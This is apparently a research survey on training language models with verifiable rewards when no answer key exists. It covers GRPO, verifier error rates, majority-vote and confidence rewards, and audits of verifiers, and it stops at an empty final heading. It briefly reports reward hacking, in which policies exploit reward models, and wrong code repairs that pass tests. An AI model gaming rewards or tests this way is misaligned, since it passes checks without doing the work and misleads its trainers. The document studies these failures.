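# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in domains without ground-truth labels

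## Verifiable rewards and what changes when there is no answer key

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check, which may compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. Developers rely on the method to improve models at mathematics and programming, where checking is easy and mostly reliable. Many other tasks, such as forecasting next year's events, making a legal argument or proposing a new scientific hypothesis, have no available answer key, so researchers who want to train models on them have to find something else to reward.

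### How the method works

Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses. In each round, the policy produces several responses, called rollouts, to the same question. A verifier, which is any program or model that decides whether an output earns a reward, then scores each rollout. For a mathematics problem, the verifier usually extracts the final number and compares it with an answer key, a set of trusted correct answers also called ground-truth labels. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make rollouts that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

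*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name RLVR. Until then, developers usually trained a second neural network, a reward model, on human preferences and used it to score the policy's responses. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 points for a verifiably correct response and zero otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 training prompts covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions whose constraints a program can check. The smaller of their two main models improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school word problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

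DeepSeek-AI (2025) obtained a much larger effect in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company trained a base model without human-written solutions to imitate, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek-AI's algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network and uses the other rollouts for the same question as the yardstick. If a question has *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

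$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the *G* rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times. The correct answer is 12. Two rollouts reach it, five give 14 and one gives 9. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update pushes the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout up or down in proportion to that number. Two further terms keep the policy from lurching: a clip on how much any one update may gain from changing a probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

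The advantages depend on how hard the question is for the current policy. If seven of the eight rollouts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only about +0.38, and the single failure about −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question.

The GRPO formula has no term for correctness. The arithmetic is the same for any source of scores, and Shao and colleagues first used GRPO with a learned reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

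### What the verifier has to get right

A verifier can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong output that earns a reward, such as a faulty program that passes because no test reaches the fault. A false negative is a right output that the verifier rejects: a checker that compares strings of characters will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2". (Youden's index, the share of right outputs a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts, puts both errors into one number.)

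Whether a reward counts as an error also depends on what it is for. A model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. Rewarding it is correct if the trainer cares only about the number, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the same reward is a false positive if the trainer wants sound reasoning.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, and in most systems it comes from a process reward model, a network trained to score them. Shao and colleagues tried both with GRPO. Under outcome supervision, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a correct first step in a failed solution loses probability along with the mistake that caused the failure. Under process supervision, each step has its own normalized score, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. In a three-step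 solution with normalized scores of +0.5, −1.0 and −0.2, tokens in the first step receive an advantage of −0.7, those in the second −1.2 and those in the third −0.2. The bad second step is penalized most, but the good first step is still penalized. Process supervision gives a finer signal, but it requires a way to judge each step.

DeepSeek-AI's training choices show how much its results depended on reliable checks. The answers to its reasoning questions were numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or programs with tests. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. This is called reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. For general requests, which it had no rule for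 checking, DeepSeek-AI used reward models trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. It named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

Verifiable rewards rely on an asymmetry between producing an answer and checking one. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid takes a long time, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. When checking is much easier than solving, a simple program can supervise a policy that solves problems the program could not solve itself.

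However, checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. A verifier used in training has a task closer to the second than it may appear, because it has to judge whatever the policy produces correctly, and training pushes the policy toward answers the verifier accepts. A check that works well on ordinary answers may therefore fail on the answers the policy produces later in training.

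In many tasks that suit RLVR, checking is easy only because someone has already solved the problem and the model's answer can be compared with theirs. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of reward sources, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that automatic scoring does not by itself remove human supervision, since each new task still needs a new answer or test. Experts are expensive, and they cannot supply answers to problems beyond their ability.

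### Four situations without an answer key

An answer key can be missing for different reasons, and the reason determines what can take its place.

Sometimes a definite answer exists but nobody has labelled it. For example, a newly written competition problem may ask for a whole number, and ordinary RLVR would apply once someone solved it. *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses problems of this kind. One model, the coach, invents mathematics problems, and another, the player, answers each of them several times. Because no one supplies solutions, the player's most common answer serves as the key, and every rollout that matches it earns a reward of 1. This majority-vote reward is a type of intrinsic reward, which trainers compute only from the policy's own outputs or probabilities. The method raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model by 4.9 points. It still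 needed some labels, because the coach's reward depended on how the player's accuracy changed on a fixed evaluation set.

A different difficulty arises when a trusted reference answer exists but is free text that no rule can match. For example, a student may correctly explain why ice floats on water while sharing hardly a phrase with the textbook's explanation. Trainers can ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the two explanations agree. They can also measure how probable the reference text becomes once the policy has reasoned about the question. With either method, a single reference may cover only part of the range of acceptable answers, as Yang and colleagues note of references in general.

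Forecasts can be labeled using real events, but the labels are late and noisy. If the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates within six months, the trainer must wait that long for the outcome or use old questions whose outcomes are already known. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a model gives a cut a 30% chance and the cut happens, the model may still have estimated the odds perfectly.

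Finally, there may be no single correct answer. Two good short stories on the same theme can have little else in common, and readers may disagree about which is better. The usual substitute for an answer key is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge applies to each response. The resulting score can be misleading even when the judge applies the rubric correctly, because the criteria may not capture what makes a story good.

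Whether a program can verify an answer depends more on the method of evaluation than on the subject. In mathematics, a program can mark a numerical answer against a key or check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary English needs a reader. Yang and colleagues point out that even when a formal proof is accepted, the formal statement may not express the theorem its author had in mind. Scientific hypotheses are harder still to evaluate because they are free text, several rival hypotheses may be worth pursuing, and the experiment that would decide between them may take years or never happen.

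### Why a rising reward is weak evidence

When the verifier uses a sound answer key, the training reward also measures how well the policy does on its training problems. If the share of rewarded rollouts rises from 25% to 60%, the policy is solving more of those problems. The improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Lambert and colleagues found that higher verified rewards did not guarantee a better average across all their benchmarks.

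This no longer holds without the answer key. The table shows two scores for each of the eight rollouts from the earlier example, one against the correct answer and one against the majority answer.

| Final answer | Number of rollouts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 14 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

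Training on the majority vote makes the wrong answer, 14, more likely and the correct answer, 12, less likely. The average reward starts at 0.625 and can rise to 1, when all eight rollouts give 14 and accuracy has dropped from 25% to zero. A developer who saw only the reward would conclude that training was going well.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a pattern in label-free training runs in which the self-assessed reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls, until in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the accuracy of the rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on intrinsic rewards succeeds early and collapses later, so a short experiment may stop while the results still look good. Researchers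 could recognize these failures because they had correct answers to compare with. On a task without correct answers, the rising reward could be mistaken for improvement.

A labelled test at the end of training can measure an improvement, but it does not settle what caused it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from two other families gained little or got worse. The explanation is still in dispute; the model may have seen the test problems before, or the training algorithm may have strengthened habits the model already had. In either case, the higher score did not prove that the reward carried any information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that studies include a random-reward comparison, use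 more than one family of models, and report a trusted reward alongside the one used in training, although a task without an answer key cannot provide a trusted reward.

Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. Some prove mathematically what a policy can learn from a faulty reward. Others test verifiers on outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, or deliberately add errors to a reward and observe how they affect training. Many experiments use tasks with an answer key but hide it during training and use it only to score the results. When no key exists, experimenters use human or model judges or wait for real-world outcomes, and developers of large systems report how well their methods worked in practice. Hidden answer keys give the clearest measurement of these, but the findings may not carry over to tasks that never had one.

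## Theory: what a model can learn from a faulty or self-made reward

Mathematical analysis can predict how a faulty reward will change a policy, even without an answer key, if its assumptions about the errors hold. The simplest assumption is that the verifier's errors are random. A reward built from the policy's own answers has errors of a different kind, and researchers disagree about how much harm they do.

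### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether verifier errors only slow GRPO down or can also change where it ends up. Their model verifier accepts a fixed share of right answers (the true-positive rate, TPR) and a fixed share of wrong ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). Beyond that, its errors are random. Youden's index is the difference between the two rates:

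$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Right rollouts earn TPR on average, and wrong rollouts earn FPR. When GRPO normalizes the rewards, subtracting the group's mean leaves the difference between them unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ rescales it, so the gap in expected advantage is

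$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

If the verifier accepts a share *q* of all rollouts, then σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's rollouts are wrong. Then *J* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, the verifier accepts 60% of all rollouts, and σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. The gap is 0.6/0.49, or about 1.22. A perfect verifier would have *J* = 1, σ = 0.5 and a gap of 2.0, so the faulty verifier still pushes the policy in the right direction, but only about 61% as strongly.

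To see where training leads, Rad and colleagues follow *p*, the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. In the limit of many small updates with learning rate η,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction of change. If *J* is above 0, the error probability falls toward zero. If *J* is 0, the error probability has no tendency to rise or fall. If *J* is below 0, the policy gradually unlearns until it is always wrong. Above zero, a lower *J* slows progress but doesn't change the end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a verifier at *J* = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

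The equation also shows that a policy with no chance of a right answer (*p* = 1) stays that way, because training has nothing to reinforce. When a question has several right solutions, the extended model predicts that GRPO will concentrate on whichever was most probable at the start, so training can reduce variety even with a perfect verifier.

Other parts of the training algorithm cannot correct for a misleading verifier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit-First VAPO* that clipping and drift penalties can shrink an update in the wrong direction but cannot reverse it.

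Rad and colleagues tested their predictions on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that initially solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. They treated each program's test results as the truth and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no penalty for drift.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
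|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the sign of *J*, and there was almost no change when *J* was zero. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would eventually catch up with the clean one, so they support the predicted direction better than the claim that all settings reach the same end point.

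Although both verifiers had *J* = 0.3, the lenient one, which accepted every right program and 70% of wrong ones, did worse than the strict one. The gap *J*/σ fits this result better than the explanation Rad and colleagues give. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with the strict verifier and 0.44 with the lenient one, so the gaps are 1.56 and 0.68. Groups of eight rollouts narrow the difference, because nearly three-quarters of the strict verifier's groups would contain no reward at all. A model can therefore learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same *J*, depending on how hard the questions are. Rad and colleagues relate the result to their formula for late training, in which the remaining error shrinks as 1/*t*² if the verifier never rejects a right answer and only as 1/*t* if it does, but that formula implies that the lenient verifier should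 do better.

Random errors also harm some models much more than *J* predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although *J* was still 0.4. The theory also assumes that the error rates are fixed, which is false if the policy learns to trigger the verifier's mistakes.

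### A penalty for drift changes the end point

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model undermines the claim of "rate, not fate". The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. Rad and colleagues show that the penalty stops the policy where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model, so a weaker reward leaves the policy closer to the reference model.

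El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty the final accuracy is strictly lower under random errors than under clean rewards, though still above the reference model's accuracy if *J* is positive. Their formula is easiest to read in terms of odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. In each round,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right)$$

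where β is the strength of the penalty and σ depends on the accuracy reached in the previous round. Take β = 1 and a reference model that is right half the time. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rises to 88% after one round and approaches 100% after a few more. With the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it rises to 77% and then settles at about 81%. Further training does not close the gap.

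### Correcting for known error rates

If trainers know how often the verifier errs, they can try to undo the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections that Cai and colleagues derived. The backward correction replaces the observed reward *r* with

$$\frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier in the example, an accepted rollout now counts as (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about +1.17, and a rejected one as −0.5. Right rollouts then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as with a perfect verifier. The correction also adds noise. When *J* is 0.1, the two possible values are 10 apart, so a few lucky or unlucky verdicts can dominate an update. GRPO's normalization removes any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards, so trainers have to apply the correction after normalization for it to have any effect.

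The forward correction changes the weights of the terms in the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate. Suppose each accepted rollout gets a weight equal to that rate, 0.1 in the example, and each rejected rollout gets a weight of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for right rollouts and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6 for wrong ones. On average, training pushes down wrong answers and applies no push to right ones, which is the correct direction. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the push.

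Both methods need an estimate of the error rates. Cai and colleagues sent about 10% of the answers their rule rejected to a second, model-based verifier. When the rule's false rejections depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. A trainer would still need such a trusted sample for a task without an answer key.

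Corrections fail when the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct labels with wrong answers that a Qwen mathematics model had produced. When half the labels were wrong, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO. Models trained with any of these methods scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on clean data.

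Applying Youden's index to one question at a time helps explain the failure. If the recorded answer to a question is a mistake that the policy often makes, the verifier rejects every correct rollout and accepts some wrong ones, so *J* is negative for that question even if the average over the data set is positive. A correction based on the average cannot reverse the resulting push toward the wrong answer.

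### Rewards from the policy's own answers

Majority voting, which uses the policy's most common answer as the key, creates the same situation whenever that answer is wrong, because every right rollout then gets no reward. If the majority is right, the reward matches the true answer key exactly and *J* is 1. In the earlier example, the majority answer was 14 and the correct answer was 12, so the vote rejects both right rollouts and accepts five of the six wrong ones, which makes *J* −0.83 for that question. These errors are far from random, because the same wrong key is used to score the whole group.

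Confidence rewards dispense with the vote and score how sure the policy is of the text it produces. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five versions:

| Reward | Definition |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the policy's distribution for the next token |
| Negative token entropy | Minus the average entropy (spread) of the policy's next-token distribution |
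| Average log-probability | Average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in the rollout |
| Sequence probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens in the rollout |
| Probability gap | Difference in probability between the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the final answer |

All five rewards tend to rise as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer continuations, whether or not those continuations are correct. The sequence-probability reward also favours short responses, because it multiplies token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.12 for twenty.

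### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* includes a theorem about where majority voting leads. Its proof starts from an idealized round of training, in which the vote stays fixed and the policy reaches the best possible balance between the reward and a KL penalty of strength β. The optimum has a known form: the probability of every rollout with the majority answer grows by a factor of *e*^(1/β), and all probabilities then shrink in proportion so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer's share was *p*, its new share is

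$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three, whether or not it is right. If it is right, accuracy on the question rises to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, accuracy falls to about 3.5%.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the share approaches 1 geometrically, and each idealized round multiplies the odds against the majority answer by *e*^(−1/β). In the limit, the policy gives only the majority answer, and the different ways of reaching it keep their initial relative probabilities. The paper extends the argument to confidence rewards, which also sharpen the policy's initial distribution.

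Real training is slower because it takes one gradient step per round instead of running to the optimum, so the values 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 are upper limits. The derivation also measures the KL penalty in each round from the policy at the start of that round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, as in the analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues, a majority share of 0.40 would rise to 0.64 and stop there with the same β.

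As a check, the paper reports training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from 6.6–15.1% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. The theorem therefore describes training on a single question, whereas ordinary training mixes hundreds of questions in each update.

If training only sharpened the answers to each question separately in this way, the majority answers would never change, so their accuracy could not rise. The average accuracy of single attempts also could not exceed the majority's initial accuracy. Published results have exceeded both limits. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run of TTRL, a majority-vote method, in which the majority accuracy of a Qwen mathematics model on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Its average accuracy on single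 attempts also ended above 66.4%. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch. All questions share the same parameters, and each update sums the gradients from every question in the batch, so a wrong vote on one question contributes only one term. Nearly all of the change in the policy's output on a question came from the other questions in the batch. The question's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in two Qwen models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, and for 0.83% in a Llama model with a batch of 64.

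The majority-vote update differs from the answer-key update only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

Here *G* is the total gradient of a batch. Shrinkage, *s*, is the fraction of the answer-key update that the vote fails to deliver. It makes the step smaller, much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection, *E*⊥, is the part at right angles to the answer-key update, and it moves the policy somewhere the answer key would not. If *R* is the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the answer-key update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

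$$\cos\theta = \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + R^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add up. Wilson and colleagues' first proposition concerns *B* vectors with typical length ℓ and average pairwise alignment ρ, which is 0 if they share no direction and 1 if they are identical:

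$$\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2 = B\,\ell^2\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A weak common direction can dominate a large sum. If 256 vectors of length 1 have no alignment, their sum has length 16, the square root of 256, but an alignment of only 0.022 raises that length to about 41.

Their second proposition applies this to the misdirection. Suppose *W* of the *B* questions in a batch have a wrong majority, and let ℓ and ρ have the subscript *e* for the errors and *g* for the answer-key gradients. Using the first formula once for the errors and once for the answer-key gradients gives

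$$R^2 = \frac{W\,\ell_e^2\,\bigl(1+(W-1)\rho_e\bigr)}{B\,\ell_g^2\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho_g\bigr)}$$

If the errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0), *R* falls toward zero as the batch grows, no matter what fraction of the votes is wrong. *R* instead levels off at (*W*/*B*)(ℓ_e/ℓ_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g) if the errors do share a direction.

For example, suppose half the majority answers are wrong, the errors have the same length as the answer-key gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unaligned, *R* is about 0.29 in a batch of 256 and falls further as the batch grows. If the errors are as well aligned with one another as the answer-key gradients are, *R* is about 0.54 at the same batch size and cannot fall below 0.5 in a batch of any size.

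By the same reasoning, if each reward is flipped independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. *J* also equals 1 − 2ε here, so this is the same loss of signal that Rad and colleagues found, without their division by σ.

### What the gradient measurements found

Wilson and colleagues tested the idea on five open models, three Qwen and two Llama, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could compute what the update would have been if the same responses had received different rewards.

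Even two updates based on the answer key differ in direction when they come from different questions. Their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, which set a ceiling for any other reward. The cosine between majority-vote and answer-key updates was close to this ceiling on every model. The largest gap was on Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine was 0.399 and the ceiling was 0.438. After correcting for noise from sampling a limited number of questions, the estimated cosines ranged from 0.997 to 1.013 (sampling error can take an estimate above 1). So, on average, the two rewards moved each model in the same direction.

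The errors also had the structure the theory requires. On Qwen3-4B-Base, answer-key gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. Majority-vote errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a purely random reward. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The majority-vote update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

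To separate the number of errors from their structure, Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the answer key | Corrected cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key with flips chosen by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
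| Answer key with more flips chosen by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for response length | not applicable | 0.969 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.415 |

The length-based flips reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, so they pushed the update in a similar direction on every question. They ruined the update even though their error rate was the same as that of the random flips. Confidence rewards have a milder form of this problem because they favour confident answers on every question. For self-certainty, the adjusted cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.

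These comparisons leave out questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, because the answer key gives no gradient for them. The majority vote can still produce an update on such questions, which made up 92 of the 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Including them left the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the answer-key update. A vote cannot find the right answer to a question that the policy always gets wrong, and a hard task without an answer key may contain many such questions.

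### Why the equivalence is local

Two rewards can give nearly the same update direction on a batch, yet training on them can lead to different accuracies. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of questions, once with the answer key and once with majority votes. After 20 steps, the majority-vote update still had a cosine of 0.97 with the answer-key update on the same batch. By then, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the answer key. In a separate comparison at step 10, doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

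Small errors that persist from step to step may explain part of the difference. Over nine steps, the average cosine similarity between errors was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the answer-key gradients, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. Nine steps is a short period, and Wilson and colleagues do not establish what else separates the runs.

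The votes also have to come from the current policy. At step 20, the original model's majority vote was correct on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current policy's. But the original model's labels produced only 63% of the answer-key update, while the current policy's labels produced 98%.

### Where the two accounts conflict

In both the sharpening theorem and the batch analysis, the reward favours the wrong answer when a question's majority answer is wrong. According to the theorem, that answer takes over during training, but in the batch analysis, the model's answers to the question mostly shift with its answers to the rest of the batch, and the majority can become right.

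They disagree because their assumptions differ. The theorem treats each question as if it had its own policy, and assumes that the first majority answer remains the majority. The runs that support this assumption trained on one question at a time, so no other questions could outweigh a wrong vote. Wilson and colleagues assume a large and varied batch, shared parameters and errors without a common direction. On the Llama model, a question's own gradient accounted for 30% of the change in its output when the batch had eight questions, but less than 1% when it had 64.

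Wilson and colleagues' training run contains evidence for both effects. Among the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 66 before training, and 13 of those (19.7%) had a right majority answer after 20 steps. Resampling alone changed 7.3% from wrong to right. Only 3 of the 68 right majority answers became wrong. None of this should happen if every question sharpens separately, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* itself reports that training on wrongly answered problems corrected others. But the policy was also becoming more committed to some of its wrong answers, since the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy on the training questions grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it barely changed in the run with the answer key.

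The accounts can both be true, because the theorem describes where repeated sharpening ends, while the batch measurements stop at step 20. Agreement with the answer key over those 20 steps does not rule out collapse after several hundred. The measurements also come from a run on one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with random rewards.

The batch analysis suggests that, for a new task, whether the majority's mistakes have something in common matters more than how often the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model has the same misconception across many questions, or when the same questions are repeated in training until their errors build up. A trainer without an answer key cannot directly measure whether the errors have something in common, because calculating them requires the answer-key gradient.

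## Audits and planted errors: how verifiers fail and what training does with the failures

The effect of a faulty verifier depends on which mistakes it makes, and researchers can count those mistakes only where they know the right verdicts. An audit counts them on a fixed set of outputs. In a planted-error experiment, researchers start with an accurate verifier, add a chosen mistake, train a policy on the faulty reward, and score the policy with the accurate verifier.

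### Error rates on fixed outputs

Rules that match an answer against a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) audited three widely used rule-based verifiers on model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. It used GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators, as the correct verdicts. About 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but recall (the share of right answers a verifier accepts) averaged 0.86 for the simplest rule and 0.93 for the best. On general-science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall ranged from 0.35 to 0.58. In one typical mistake, a rule rejected "45°" because the key had π/4.

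This audit relied on another model's labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids that by constructing test cases with known verdicts. Xin rewrites a trusted answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection by the verifier is a false negative. To test for false positives, Xin makes changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, and checks whether the verifier still accepts the answer.

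Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Each verifier accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites it was designed to handle. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default configuration. One verifier rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, because it tolerated a relative error of 0.01%. Its average false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, does not reveal that threshold. Real models do not produce the rewrites in these proportions, so the percentages do not predict error rates in training.

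Software tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and found that 15.3% of the programs that passed those tests failed a larger set of about a hundred. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also reject correct programs. In the same audit, 61.9% of the replacement tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference repair.

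Judges often accept wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues in which a language model checking MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Youden's index is therefore about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

There are exceptions, where the judge errs mainly by rejecting right answers. One reward model in the synthesis accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that verifiers fine-tuned to compare answers had agreement rates below 90%, mainly because of low recall, while Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 92.26%. A trainer therefore cannot assume that all judges err in the same direction.

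Accuracy also varies between scientific fields. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on 2,500 expert-labelled answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science, including right answers rewritten in equivalent forms. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 84.9% of them correctly overall but only 74.6% of those in physics. The set over-represents answers on which models disagreed, so these figures probably understate accuracy on ordinary answers.

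### Why audits can mislead

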